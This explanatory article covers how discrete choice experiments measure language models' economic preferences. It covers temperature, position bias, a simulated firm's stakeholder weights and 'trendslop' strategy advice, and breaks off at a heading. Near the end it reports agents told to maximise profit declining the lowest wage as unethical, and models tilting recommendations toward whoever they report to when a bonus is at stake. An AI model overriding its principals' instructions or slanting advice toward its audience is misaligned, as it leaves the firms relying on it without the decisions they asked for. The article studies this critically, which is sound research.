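# Do large language models have stable economic preferences? Evidence from discrete choice experiments

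## How choice experiments measure preferences, and what changes when a language model answers

In a discrete choice experiment, a subject repeatedly picks one option from a small menu, and the researcher varies the options' features. The researcher uses these choices to estimate trade-offs, such as how much more a traveller will pay for a shorter flight, or how much profit a manager will give up to keep staff. Economists developed the method to study people, and recently they and AI researchers have begun to use it with large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

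Researchers run choice experiments on language models for two reasons. Some want to understand the decisions that people and firms now delegate to these models. Someone who asks for a sensible portfolio, for example, rarely says how much risk is too much, so the model has to decide. Other researchers want a cheap substitute for human respondents. The first group needs evidence that a model's choices follow a consistent disposition of its own, while the second needs evidence that they match what people would choose. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

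### From menus to trade-offs

Each option in a menu is a bundle of attributes, the features that the researcher varies, and each attribute takes one of a few levels. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, the options were hypothetical treatments for a potentially life-threatening disease and the attributes were their outcomes. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so no subject sees them all. *Enhancing Engagement of Fathers in Web-Based Preventive Parenting Programs* had 54 possible programmes, which make 1,431 different pairs, and used 25 of those pairs, drawn at random.

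The standard tool for turning picks into trade-offs is the random utility model. Each option has a systematic value, which depends on its attributes, plus some random noise, and the subject chooses the option with the highest total. With people, the noise stands for whatever the researcher cannot see, such as personal tastes or a lapse of attention. Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 economics prize, worked out a practical version. As the Nobel Prize (2018) website's background paper on his work explains, one particular distribution for the noise (the Gumbel distribution) gives a very simple formula for the choice probabilities, the logit model. For options A and B with systematic values V(A) and V(B), measured in units of noise:

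P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))]

The same formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. The natural logarithm of the odds equals V(A) − V(B). Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, log-odds of 1 mean choosing A 73% of the time, and log-odds of 2 mean choosing it 88% of the time.

Mohammadi, in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked language models to choose between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. A human traveller might choose A 43% of the time at these prices and 57% of the time if B cost $410. The $60 increase would raise the log-odds of choosing A from about −0.3 to about 0.3, or 0.01 per dollar. At the original prices, A's $150 saving alone would put the log-odds at 1.5. Since they are −0.3, the three extra hours must lower them by 1.8,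 or 0.6 per hour. Dividing 0.6 by 0.01 gives $60, the amount this traveller would pay to save an hour, which economists call willingness to pay.

Real studies have more attributes, and many more menus than unknown weights. The researcher then uses maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

McFadden tested the method by forecasting use of San Francisco's BART line before it opened. His team surveyed travellers in the area and predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But he wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because its models overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how much they would use buses once the railway was running. Similarly, a language model's average answer can match the human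 average even when the trade-offs behind it differ from people's.

### Why choices reveal only ratios

Suppose that for a second traveller each dollar counts for 0.02 and each hour for 1.2. On the original menu the log-odds of A are −0.6, so this traveller picks A 35% of the time. The second traveller may care twice as much as the first about both money and time, or may have the same tastes and choose with half as much noise. Both explanations predict the same probabilities on every menu, so no number of choices could distinguish them. The choices do reveal the ratio of the two weights, which is $60 an hour for both travellers.

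The scale-noise problem is that choice data can't separate the size of the weights from the amount of noise. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire uses a scale parameter that rises as the noise falls, and the data identify only the product of this scale and each weight. Researchers usually set the scale to 1 and read the weights in those units. Heiss notes that adding the same constant to the value of every option doesn't change the probabilities, so the values have no natural zero either.

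Comparing raw weights between subjects is risky. If one model shows a larger weight on wages than another, wages may matter more to its choices, or its answers may be less noisy. Ratios of weights avoid this problem because the noise-dependent scale cancels out. Willingness to pay and stakeholder weights are both ratios. A stakeholder weight is the estimated share of importance that shareholders, employees, consumers or society have in a model's choices.

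Bierlaire also shows that as the noise grows without limit, every option becomes equally likely to be chosen, whatever its attributes, and that as the noise shrinks to zero, the subject always picks the best option. A perfectly consistent chooser reveals less per question. If a noiseless traveller who values an hour at $60 always takes flight B at $350, the researcher learns only that an hour is worth more than $50. If the same traveller always takes A when B costs $410, an hour must be worth less than $70. Asking either question again adds nothing, so narrowing the range further takes new menus.

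### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Given all the text so far, it computes an output score for every token in its vocabulary. (Machine-learning papers call these scores "logits", a name easily confused with the logit model.) A fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the simplest choice experiments, the model has to reply with one letter, so a single draw determines the choice.

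Before the draw, the software divides all the scores by a setting called temperature. With two options labelled A and B:

log-odds of A = (score of A − score of B) / temperature

The same logit formula gives the probability of each answer from a language model, with output scores in place of the systematic values and temperature in place of the noise. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the correspondence is exact. Their proof doesn't show that the scores measure anything worth calling a preference, and they treat that as a separate question to test.

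Temperature alone can make the same scores look like indifference or like conviction. Suppose the score of A exceeds the score of B by 0.5:

| Temperature | Log-odds of A | Share of answers choosing A | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 56% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 84% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 100% |

The model's preference between A and B is the same in all of these rows. In practice, default temperatures differ between models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists defaults of 1 for GPT-4o, 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 and 0.7 for Qwen 2.5. If a researcher ran all four at their defaults, differences in their choice shares would reflect temperature as well as preferences. This is the scale-noise problem again, so it is safer to compare ratios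 of trade-offs.

At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should give the same answer every time but often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic has limited precision, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. These differences can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

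How much of this a researcher can see depends on the model. With open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, one run per menu gives the exact scores. Commercial providers often hide the scores, so the researcher has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Some newer products are more restrictive. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted an error message about token probabilities being unavailable for reasoning models, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature the user sets. The researcher can still estimate ratios with such a model, but cannot tell how much of the noise comes from the temperature setting.

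Reasoning models bring another complication because they write out a long passage of working before the final answer, and each token of it is sampled at random. The working has usually determined the answer before the model reaches the letter A or B, so the scores at that last step reflect one line of reasoning rather than the whole range of answers the model might have given. Buchanan and Foster used only models that answer without such a passage.

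### Thousands of answers and no memory

A person asked the same question twice in an afternoon may remember the first answer and try to match it. People also get tired, which is one reason to show each person a couple of dozen menus rather than a thousand.

A language model has no such memory unless someone supplies it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service usually keeps nothing between requests, so a developer who wants a conversation sends the whole history each time. A newer feature, still in testing, can store the conversation for a short while. A researcher who leaves the history out can ask the same question ten thousand times without earlier answers carrying over. Buchanan and Foster ran every query in its own isolated session for this reason.

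Wang and colleagues had models divide 100 points between two accounts in 25 rounds. One version presented the rounds one at a time and included the earlier exchanges, and another put all 25 in a single prompt. The single prompt made the choices of Llama and Qwen less consistent with any one set of preferences but made no difference to GPT-4o or DeepSeek. A study should therefore report, as part of its design, whether the model can see its other answers.

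The lack of memory also changes what a large sample means. A thousand people have a thousand sets of tastes, whereas a thousand answers to one prompt are all draws from a single probability distribution. If the true share for A is 62%, the share in a thousand answers will usually be within three percentage points of that, and the share in ten thousand within one. This precision is useful, but it applies only to the exact text of the prompt and doesn't show how the model would answer the same question in other words.

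The stakes also differ. Experimental economists prefer to pay people according to their choices, so that careless answers cost participants money. A model can receive only a description of a payment. Of the twelve published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four included such a description, six did not, and two included one for only some tasks.

### Six tests of stability

"Stable" can mean several things, and a model may have some of them without the others. It helps to treat them as separate tests.

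- Repetition: the researcher sends exactly the same prompt again.
- Swapped order: the options trade places, and nothing else changes.
- Rewording: the question keeps its meaning but changes its words, punctuation or layout.
- New context: the same options appear in a different setting, for instance as a choice for a small family firm and then for a listed bank.
- Extra option: the menu gains a third option, and the researcher checks the odds between the original two.
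- Different tasks: the researcher looks for the same underlying preference in another kind of problem, for instance aversion to risk in portfolios and then in job offers.

Swapping the order and rewording the question both test invariance, which means giving the same answer to questions that differ only in ways that should not matter. Failing either test is hard to excuse. Changing the answer when the context changes may be justified, because a bank and a family firm may have good reasons to choose differently. Mohammadi asks researchers to declare in advance which changes affect only how the question is presented and which are meant to alter the answer, and that seems right here. Consistency across different tasks is the most demanding test, and people do not do well on it either. Buchanan and Foster cite several studies in which people's attitudes to risk differed between domains.

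The logit model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. People break this rule for good reasons. If the third option closely resembles one of the first two, it will draw most of its choices from that one, an objection the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. Buchanan and Foster therefore test the rule by adding a portfolio with a lower expected return and more risk than both of the others, which nobody who likes returns and dislikes risk should want. Within a single prompt, the formula a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities guarantees that the odds between A and B depend only on their own two scores. But adding option C changes the prompt, so the model recomputes all its scores and the odds between A and B can shift.

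Repeating a question is a serious test of whether a person chooses consistently. *Experience and rationality under risk* reports that subjects who were close to indifferent made the same choice the second time in 70.8% of cases, and that reversal rates of up to a third are common. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, the figure for a repeated menu was 57.9%. When a language model answers, repetition mostly tests the temperature setting. In the table above, changing the temperature raises the chance that two answers agree from 53% to 99%, even though the output scores stay the same.

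A model at low temperature can therefore pass a repetition test and fail every other test of stability. Mohammadi gave the flight question to Muse Glimmer, which chose the cheaper flight with probability 0.438. Inserting four invisible characters after the question raised the probability to 0.531. At temperature 0, the model would always choose the expensive flight in the first version and the cheaper one in the second, so a researcher who tested only for repetition would report perfect stability in both cases, but with opposite preferences. Visible but meaningless changes can have a larger effect. Adding five blank lines lowered the same probability for another model, Gemma 4 12B, from 0.915 to 0.593.

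Mohammadi chose these two cases to show that the effect exists, so they do not indicate how common it is. However common it is, repeating the same prompt only samples the same distribution again, which cannot reveal how the model would respond to a different prompt.

### Separating content from position

Of the six tests, a failure on the order-swapping test is the easiest to correct. Many language models have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the menu. To correct for it, researchers can use mirrored presentation, in which they ask the same question again with the options swapped and combine the two answers.

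Suppose a model chooses between two strategies for a firm, X and Y. It picks X 80% of the time when X is listed first and 40% of the time when X is listed second. Does the model prefer X?

Convert both shares to log-odds. For 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are 1.39. For 40% the odds are 2 to 3, and the log-odds are −0.41. Now assume that the content of X adds a fixed amount to its log-odds wherever it stands, and that first place adds a fixed amount which second place takes away:

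content + position = 1.39

content − position = −0.41

Half the sum gives a content effect of 0.49, and half the difference gives a position effect of 0.90. Without the position effect, the model would choose X 62% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. So there is a preference for X, but the position effect is nearly twice as large. If the two strategies were identical, the model would still choose whichever came first about 71% of the time.

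Buchanan and Foster use the same correction, but they halve the difference between the two gaps where the content calculation above halves the sum. They record both gaps as label A minus label B, so swapping the options reverses the sign of the content effect. They also measure the bias directly by offering a model two identical portfolios. Any departure from an even split must come from an option's place or its label. This test can't separate the two effects, because label A always comes first.

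The 62% depends on the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds to 2.77 and −0.81. The model then picks X 94% of the time when X is first and 31% when it is second, and the corrected preference rises to 73%. The ratio of content to position stays at 0.55, as expected from the scale-noise problem. At temperature 0, the model always picks X when X is first and never when it is second. The calculation fails because both log-odds are infinite, and the researcher can conclude only that position outweighs content for this pair. A researcher who can see the model's output scores can still calculate the size of both effects.

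The correction also assumes that being listed first gives an option the same advantage in both presentations. A model might favour the first option more strongly when it is a particular strategy, and two answers are not enough to detect that. The correction does not account for wording either. The 62% comes from one phrasing of the question, and another might give 45%.

### What an answer might be evidence of

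A model that passes all these tests might, for example, prefer a strategy that raises wages to one that raises dividends, whichever option comes first, under several wordings and for several kinds of firm. There are still at least three ways to interpret that result.

A language model's answer may show a disposition of the model's own, in the limited sense that it would make the same trade-off if it were running part of a business. The answer may instead reflect views in the training text, with the model responding as a typical writer on the subject would. Or it may be a guess at what the user wants to hear, based on hints in the question.

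Subjects in human experiments can work out what a study is looking for and answer accordingly, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. Wang and colleagues list keeping these effects small as a basic principle of experimental design. The concern is at least as strong for language models, because developers commonly train them further on people's judgements of which answers are better.

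Indirect evidence suggests that models readily pick up hints. When Mohammadi told Gemma 4 12B in one sentence that the respondent was a consumer, without mentioning tastes or income, its probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to about one half. Two sentences describing a budget-conscious consumer raised it to almost 1. Attributes can carry hints too. Mohammadi cites Gui and Toubia's argument that changing a price in the prompt can also change what the model infers about things the prompt never mentions. For example, a $350 ticket might suggest a business traveller, and the model may then answer as that traveller would, while the researcher believes that only the price has changed.

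A model's choices can be consistent without showing which preferences, if any, it has when nobody assigns it a role. Wang and colleagues assigned models various personas, including different occupations, and found that the personas shifted the models' preferences without making their choices less coherent. A model could therefore pass a test of rationality both as a banker and as a nurse while expressing different preferences in each role. To learn what a model prefers without an assigned role, researchers have to measure its default preference, the trade-off it makes when its instructions leave the choice open.

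The three readings lead to different predictions. If the model is guessing, its answers should change when the prompt changes who is asking but keeps the menu the same. If it is reproducing people's views, its answers should match human data and shift in the right direction when the prompt names a different population. If it has a disposition of its own, that disposition should persist across users and appear in the model's actions as well as its menu choices. These readings can overlap, because a habit absorbed from training text is still a habit. For a firm that has delegated decisions to the model, whether the habit holds matters more than where it came from. A market researcher cares more about whether customers share the habit, because even a very stable one is useless as survey data if they do not.

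## A simulated firm: how one model weighs shareholders, employees, consumers and society

A company that lets a language model set wages or prices also lets it decide whose interests to put first. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski built a simulated firm to find out whom a model favours when it has no instructions on the matter. They recorded its choices from 1,000 menus and used them to estimate how much weight it gave to shareholders, employees, consumers and society.

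The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The weight it gave to shareholders, employees, consumers and society may not carry over to other models. *EconEvals* (2025) introduced tests of how AI agents handle economic trade-offs with no right answer, such as efficiency against equality. The leading models of the time differed in their results.

### The firm and its four groups

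The manager of the simulated firm chooses how much to produce (Q), what wage to pay (W) and how much social investment to make (R, from 0 to 1). To sell more, the firm has to lower its price, which is p = α − βQ. Each unit of output takes λ units of labour, and workers accept any wage of at least ω. The firm also pays a fixed cost F and other production costs of c per unit. Full social investment costs the firm δ per unit of output and benefits society by ε per unit.

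Foster and Rawski measure each group's welfare in money:

- Shareholders get the profit, pQ − λWQ − cQ − F − δRQ.
- Employees get whatever they earn above the minimum they would accept, (W − ω)λQ.
- Consumers get the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, which comes to βQ²/2.
- Society gets the benefit of the social investment, εRQ.

For each scenario, a program drew new values for the costs and the other constants from narrow ranges, such as 5 to 7 for the minimum wage ω. The program then picked one of the three decisions at random, held the other two fixed and generated two to five options.

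In a wage menu, every extra dollar for employees costs shareholders one dollar, so the choice depends on how the model weighs those two groups. In a social investment menu, each dollar of lost profit gives society between $4.50 and $11. A manager who simply added up weighted dollars would therefore always invest the maximum, even if a dollar for society counted only a quarter as much as a dollar for shareholders. Consumers' welfare varies only in the output menus, so the consumer weight is estimated from about a third of the scenarios, and it is also the least precise of the four.

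A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, described the numbers in words. For each scenario, it wrote a system prompt that gave the smaller model its role as manager, and a message that set out the options and what each group would receive. The smaller model answered at a temperature of 0.1, which removed most of the randomness from its sampling. Foster and Rawski recorded one choice per scenario.

### A utility function that allows for balance

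To estimate the weights, Foster and Rawski use a random utility model in which the systematic value of an option combines the four welfare figures:

V = [θ(SH) × shareholders^ρ + θ(EM) × employees^ρ + θ(CU) × consumers^ρ + θ(SOC) × society^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The four θs are the stakeholder weights. None can be negative, and they add up to 1. The substitution parameter, ρ, controls how far a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another.

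Suppose two groups have equal weights and there is $20 to divide. When ρ is 1, substitution is perfect and the function adds up weighted dollars, so giving each group $10 and giving one group all $20 both have a value of 10. When ρ is 0.5, the even split still has a value of 10, but giving everything to one group has a value of only 5. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off group counts. In slides from 2026, Foster and Rawski compare the case where ρ is 1 to utilitarianism, and the minus infinity case to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first. When ρ is above 1, unequal splits have a higher value than equal ones. For example, when ρ is 2, giving everything to one group has a value of about 14, while the even split still has a value of 10.

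Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how strongly the ideal division between two groups responds when helping one of them becomes more expensive. It stays the same regardless of how much the groups already have.

With no description of the company, the model's choices implied these weights:

- employees 0.381
- shareholders 0.339
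- society 0.151
- consumers 0.128

The estimate of ρ was 0.794, which gives an elasticity of about 4.9. Foster and Rawski conclude that the model puts the firm's insiders ahead of everyone else. The order of the top two groups, employees and shareholders, is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

### One wage menu, worked through

The paper prints a wage menu with four options. In all of them the price is $12.62 and the firm makes 4.49 units, so consumers and society get the same whichever wage the model picks. The amounts for shareholders and employees always add up to about $24.75, so the model decides only how to divide that sum between them.

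The scores in this table are θ(SH) × shareholders^ρ + θ(EM) × employees^ρ, using the baseline weights. They leave out the terms for consumers and society and the final power of 1/ρ, neither of which affects the ranking.

| Wage | Shareholders | Employees | Score with ρ = 1 | Score with ρ = 0.794, loss counted as zero | Score with ρ = 0.794, $10 added to each amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.07 | $20.29 | $4.46 | 8.58 | 4.95 | 8.26 |
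| $8.03 | $15.64 | $9.12 | 8.78 | 5.21 | 8.42 |
| $8.19 | $14.86 | $9.89 | 8.81 | 5.24 | 8.44 |
| $11.32 | −$0.31 | $25.07 | 9.45 | 4.92 | 8.48 |

With perfect substitution, moving a dollar from shareholders to employees adds 0.381 to the score and subtracts 0.339, a net gain of 0.042 for every dollar moved. This small difference in weights is enough to make the highest wage score best, even though the firm loses money at that wage.

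A lower ρ changes this, because each extra dollar counts for less when it goes to a group that already has a lot. At ρ = 0.794, the ideal division gives employees about $15.80 and shareholders about $9, at a wage of about $9.40. None of the options is close to that wage. The best available is $8.19, and the $11.32 wage drops from first place to last.

So the ranking depends on the substitution parameter as much as on the weights, and the estimate of that parameter isn't precise enough to determine the ranking. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.663 to 0.926, and at 0.926 the highest wage is the best option again.

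The shareholders' loss causes a further problem, because a negative number raised to the power 0.794 has no real value. Strictly speaking, the formula therefore gives the $11.32 option no score. One workaround is to count the loss as zero. Another, which Foster and Rawski propose in slides that were online in February 2026, is to add the same constant to every welfare figure so that all of them become positive. The paper does not explain how they handled losses in the published estimates.

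The choice of method changes which wage ranks first, as the last column of the table shows. Adding $10 to every amount makes the groups' amounts proportionally closer, which brings the function closer to simple addition and puts the highest wage, $11.32, back in first place. Adding $1 would have left $8.19 first. But another menu in the paper includes a loss of $7.96, so a constant that works for both menus must be larger than $7.96, and any such constant puts $11.32 first here. Without knowing the adjustment, a reader can't tell which wage the published estimates predict.

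### Noise, order and repetition

Stakeholder weights usually avoid the scale-noise problem because they are ratios, but these don't quite. Foster and Rawski fix the noise at a standard size and also require the weights to add up to 1, although either restriction would have been enough. With both, a change in the amount of noise shows up as a change in the weights.

Suppose a model chooses between two wages, one of which gives employees $10 more, and assume perfect substitution. If the model picks the higher wage 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41, so its weights for employees and shareholders must differ by 0.04. If a second model picks the higher wage 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.2, so its weights must differ by 0.22. But the second model might have the same priorities as the first and choose more consistently.

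The units matter for the same reason. With the amounts in the table, perfect substitution and the baseline weights, the logit model predicts that Llama will choose the $11.32 wage 41% of the time. The paper prints the same menu with the welfare amounts multiplied by 100, so employees receive $2,507 at that wage. With those amounts and the same weights, the model predicts that Llama will choose $11.32 almost every time. Foster and Rawski say that they scaled the amounts up, but not which version they used for the estimates.

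Foster and Rawski acknowledge the noise problem in their slides. They add a separate parameter for the strength of the preference, which they propose to estimate by running every scenario at several temperatures, for example 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They would treat the temperature as a known amount of noise. At high temperatures, a weak preference would fade towards an even split, while a strong one would still be visible.

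This would be an improvement, but the prompts in this experiment encourage the model to think through the trade-offs before it chooses. Temperature then affects every word of the analysis, so doubling the temperature does not necessarily double the noise in the final choice.

Position bias is probably a smaller worry. The paper's wage menu lists $8.19, $11.32, $7.07 and $8.03, in no particular order, and its other printed menu is also unsorted. If that is typical, a habit of picking the first option would favour high wages in some scenarios and low wages in others, which over 1,000 scenarios would mostly add noise. With the noise fixed, though, this would still affect the weights. Foster and Rawski do not describe a procedure for randomizing the order or report a mirrored presentation, so the size of any position bias is unknown.

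They also asked about each scenario only once, in its own wording. The average therefore doesn't depend on any one phrasing, but the data can't show whether the model would have chosen differently if the same numbers had been worded differently, or even if the same prompt had been repeated. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), each model ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, 50 times per decision, with the order of the stakeholders varied at random between samples. This repetition shows how much the ranking changes when only the order and the sampling vary.

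### Two versions of society's welfare

The weight for society warrants more caution than the others. In an earlier draft, online in August 2025, Foster and Rawski described a different problem, in which production caused pollution and the manager decided how much to clean up. Society's welfare, −ε(1 − R)Q, was always negative. The later paper replaces the pollution with a social benefit, yet the baseline weights, the substitution parameter and the results for the three types of firm are identical in both versions to three decimal places.

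Two different sets of menus would almost certainly produce different estimates. The printed menus also suggest an error in the revision. In the wage menu, society loses $15.63 in the draft but gains $1,563 in the later version. The new formula can't produce a gain that large. With social investment at 27% and output at 4.49 units, society could receive at most about $667 in the enlarged units. In the other printed menu, society gains $3,581 with social investment at only 1%, although the formula allows no more than $43. Both gains match the draft's pollution damage, multiplied by 100 and without the minus sign.

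The estimates can describe only one of the two experiments, and it isn't clear which. If they come from the pollution version, the problem with negative numbers is much worse, because every option had a negative figure for society.

The comparison between employees and shareholders is more reliable. The employee formula is the same in both versions, and the shareholder formula differs only in what the social spending pays for. In the wage menus, society's figure is the same for every option, so under perfect substitution it doesn't affect the comparison.

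### How neutral was the neutral prompt?

Foster and Rawski call the baseline "context-free". They told the larger model that wrote the messages never to suggest how to evaluate the options or which stakeholders to consider. The model made such a suggestion anyway in the message for the four-option wage menu, which states that the firm's goal is "to balance the interests of different stakeholders" and to ensure the long-term sustainability of the business.

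More subtly, the system prompt tells the manager that wages affect employee satisfaction and the firm's ability to attract and retain talent. In the simulation they affect neither, because workers accept any wage above the minimum and never leave. But the model had only the prompt to go on, and a manager who cared only about profit might well raise wages after reading it. Some of the 0.381 weight on employees could therefore reflect profit-seeking rather than concern for employees.

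These hints make it harder to treat the baseline as a default preference. One pair of printed prompts doesn't show how many of the 1,000 scenarios contained similar language. Anyone with all the prompts could check whether the language affects the weights by estimating them separately for scenarios that mention balance and those that don't.

### Telling the model what kind of firm it runs

For their second study, Foster and Rawski used the same scenarios but described the firm in the system prompt. They randomly assigned each scenario to a profit-maximizing firm, a firm that treats all stakeholders equally or a non-profit. The prompt also named an industry and a strategic objective that fit the type of firm. For example, the manager of a profit-maximizing carmaker had to capture a growing share of the electric vehicle market, while the manager of a non-profit one had to expand community-based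 electric vehicle programmes.

The prompts also included much more direct instructions, which Foster and Rawski quote in their slides. The manager of the profit-maximizing firm had to explain why the option with the highest shareholder return was best and why shareholders should always come first. In the equal-treatment version, the manager had to give the same kind of explanation for treating all stakeholders as equally as possible. In the non-profit version, the manager had to prioritize only the joint interests of customers, employees and society.

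| | No description | Profit-maximizing | Equal treatment | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 0.339 | 0.573 | 0.340 | 0.301 |
| Employees | 0.381 | 0.414 | 0.422 | 0.348 |
| Consumers | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.162 |
| Society | 0.151 | 0.012 | 0.124 | 0.189 |
| Substitution parameter | 0.794 | 1.170 | 0.442 | 0.796 |

The profit-maximizing description had the largest effect, raising the shareholder weight by 0.234 and reducing the weights for consumers and society almost to zero. Under these estimates, the lowest of the four wage options is the best choice. Because of how the estimates treat noise, part of the rise in the shareholder weight might reflect more consistent choices, but that alone is unlikely to explain why it overtook the employee weight.

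The employee weight rose under this description, from 0.381 to 0.414, although the change was not statistically significant. Foster and Rawski mistakenly write that it fell slightly. Employees did count for less relative to shareholders. Under perfect substitution, a dollar for employees counted as much as $1.12 for shareholders in the baseline, but only 72 cents in the profit-maximizing firm.

The substitution parameter of 1.170 is odd. A value above 1 means the manager prefers lopsided outcomes for their own sake, and Foster and Rawski restrict the parameter to 1 or less in their slides. The model may simply have picked the highest-profit option in many menus, and a function with a parameter above 1 would fit those choices well.

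Calling the firm a non-profit lowered the shareholder weight by only 0.038, about a sixth as much as calling it a profit-maximizer raised it. Shareholders kept almost a third of the total weight, even though the manager was supposed to ignore them. This may be because the shareholder figure is also the firm's profit. A charity can't run at a loss for long, so a sensible manager would still pay attention to profit.

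For the equal-treatment firm, Foster and Rawski discuss only the weights and find little change. The estimates are far from the 0.25 each that equal weights would require. But the substitution parameter fell from 0.794 to 0.442, a drop of more than three standard errors. In this function, a lower substitution parameter means a stronger preference for balanced outcomes. An instruction to treat everyone as equally as possible is most naturally read as a request for such outcomes, so the model may have followed it better than the weights suggest.

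Besides using prompts to give a model a company's priorities, Foster and Rawski fine-tuned three copies of Llama to assign particular weights to those priorities.

### Instability or obedience?

Adding a paragraph to the prompt moved the model's shareholder weight from 0.339 to 0.573. Foster and Rawski predicted these shifts and count them as a partial success rather than as evidence that the model has no stable preference, because a firm wants a manager that adapts to its goals.

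That seems right for a change in a company's aims, which, unlike the order of the options, ought to affect the answer. A person who leaves a charity to run a bank will make different decisions, but nobody concludes that she has no preferences. The shifts do rule out the simpler claim that Llama applies the same weights in every job.

In an article by Ivey Business School, where both researchers work, Foster describes telling AI agents to maximize shareholder profit and then giving them a choice of several wages, all of which the employees were comfortable with. The agents avoided the lowest wage and described it as unethical in their written reasoning. Foster takes such departures from instructions as evidence that a language model "has its own economic preferences", as a person does.

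Foster and Rawski treat such cases as a principal-agent problem, in which someone hired to make decisions has different aims from the employer. They quote an answer in which the manager of a profit-maximizing firm argues for "a more balanced approach" and picks an option that gives employees $1,627.45 and shareholders $731.90.

The estimates offer some support for this reading. The employee weight stays between 0.348 and 0.422 across the four conditions, a narrower range than for any other group. If Llama has a disposition of its own in this experiment, it is most likely concern for employees.

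But the model's instructions were mixed. The printed system prompt for a profit-maximizing chemical company instructs the manager to always put shareholder returns first, but a few lines earlier it instructs the manager to consider the "broader social and environmental implications" of its choices. The message that accompanies a printed wage menu goes further and requires the manager to balance the welfare of shareholders, employees, customers and society. A model that gives shareholders most of the money and employees a good share of the rest may be responding to all of these instructions.

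A simple test would be to remove the sentences about balance from the prompt, so that it asks only for profit. If the employee weight stayed near 0.4, Foster's interpretation would be much stronger. If it fell to zero, the apparent preference would have been a compromise between conflicting instructions.

A role can also influence a model in ways that nobody asked for. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight models from eight companies on investment recommendations and varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or the audit function. When a bonus was at stake, the recommended cuts to research and marketing were larger by 8.1 percentage points for models that reported to the chief executive, 3.5 points for those that reported to the board and 4.3 points for those that reported to audit. The researchers chose the models partly to include some they expected to respond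 more and some less, so the averages don't describe AI models in general.

How much a firm should spend on research doesn't depend on who reads the recommendation. So the extra research cuts recommended to the chief executive are harder to defend as obedience than Llama's shift towards shareholders, which followed an explicit instruction.

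## Strategic dilemmas: what models recommend and whether company context changes it

Foster and Rawski listed payoffs for each option in their menus, but a manager who asks a chatbot for strategic advice rarely does. The manager is more likely to ask whether to compete on price or on quality, or whether to automate a job or give the person who does it better tools. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put questions like these to seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to see whether the advice would depend on the company.

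### Seven either-or choices

Each question set two strategies against each other:

- exploration or exploitation (looking for new opportunities or making the most of existing strengths)
- centralization or decentralization
- the short term or the long term
- competition or collaboration
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation or commoditization (offering something distinctive or competing on low cost)
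- automation or augmentation (replacing workers with technology or using it to help them)

Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the test assumes the models' recommendations should vary from case to case if they were responding to the details.

The models recommended differentiation, augmentation and the long term for almost any company, and they also leaned towards decentralization, collaboration and incremental innovation. They clearly disagreed only on whether to choose exploration or exploitation. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, ChatGPT tended to favour exploration, while other models leaned more towards exploitation.

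The researchers used open questions in some prompts and requested pros and cons in others, and they varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate. They ran 15,000 simulations across the seven models, according to Rogelberg. Romasanta and colleagues found that better prompts and richer company context both had a limited effect. Detailed context shifted recommendations by about 11%, according to the newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief.

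The 11% figure is hard to interpret without the starting point. If it means percentage points, it could describe a fall from 95% to 84%, which lowers the log-odds by 1.29, or a fall from 55% to 44%, which lowers them by 0.44. Measured in log-odds, the context has nearly three times as much effect in the first case, but the model's usual recommendation changes only in the second. A leaning close to 100% can therefore seem fixed even when the context affects the model's recommendations.

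When the prompt allowed it, models often recommended both options at once, for example differentiation and low costs. The Duisburg-Essen summary warns managers about these hybrid answers because a firm that pursues both can end up without clear priorities. Hybrid answers also complicate measurement. A model that recommends both strategies nine times out of ten, but picks differentiation whenever it has to choose one, would give the same forced-choice answers as a model that always recommends against low-cost competition.

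### How specific the context is

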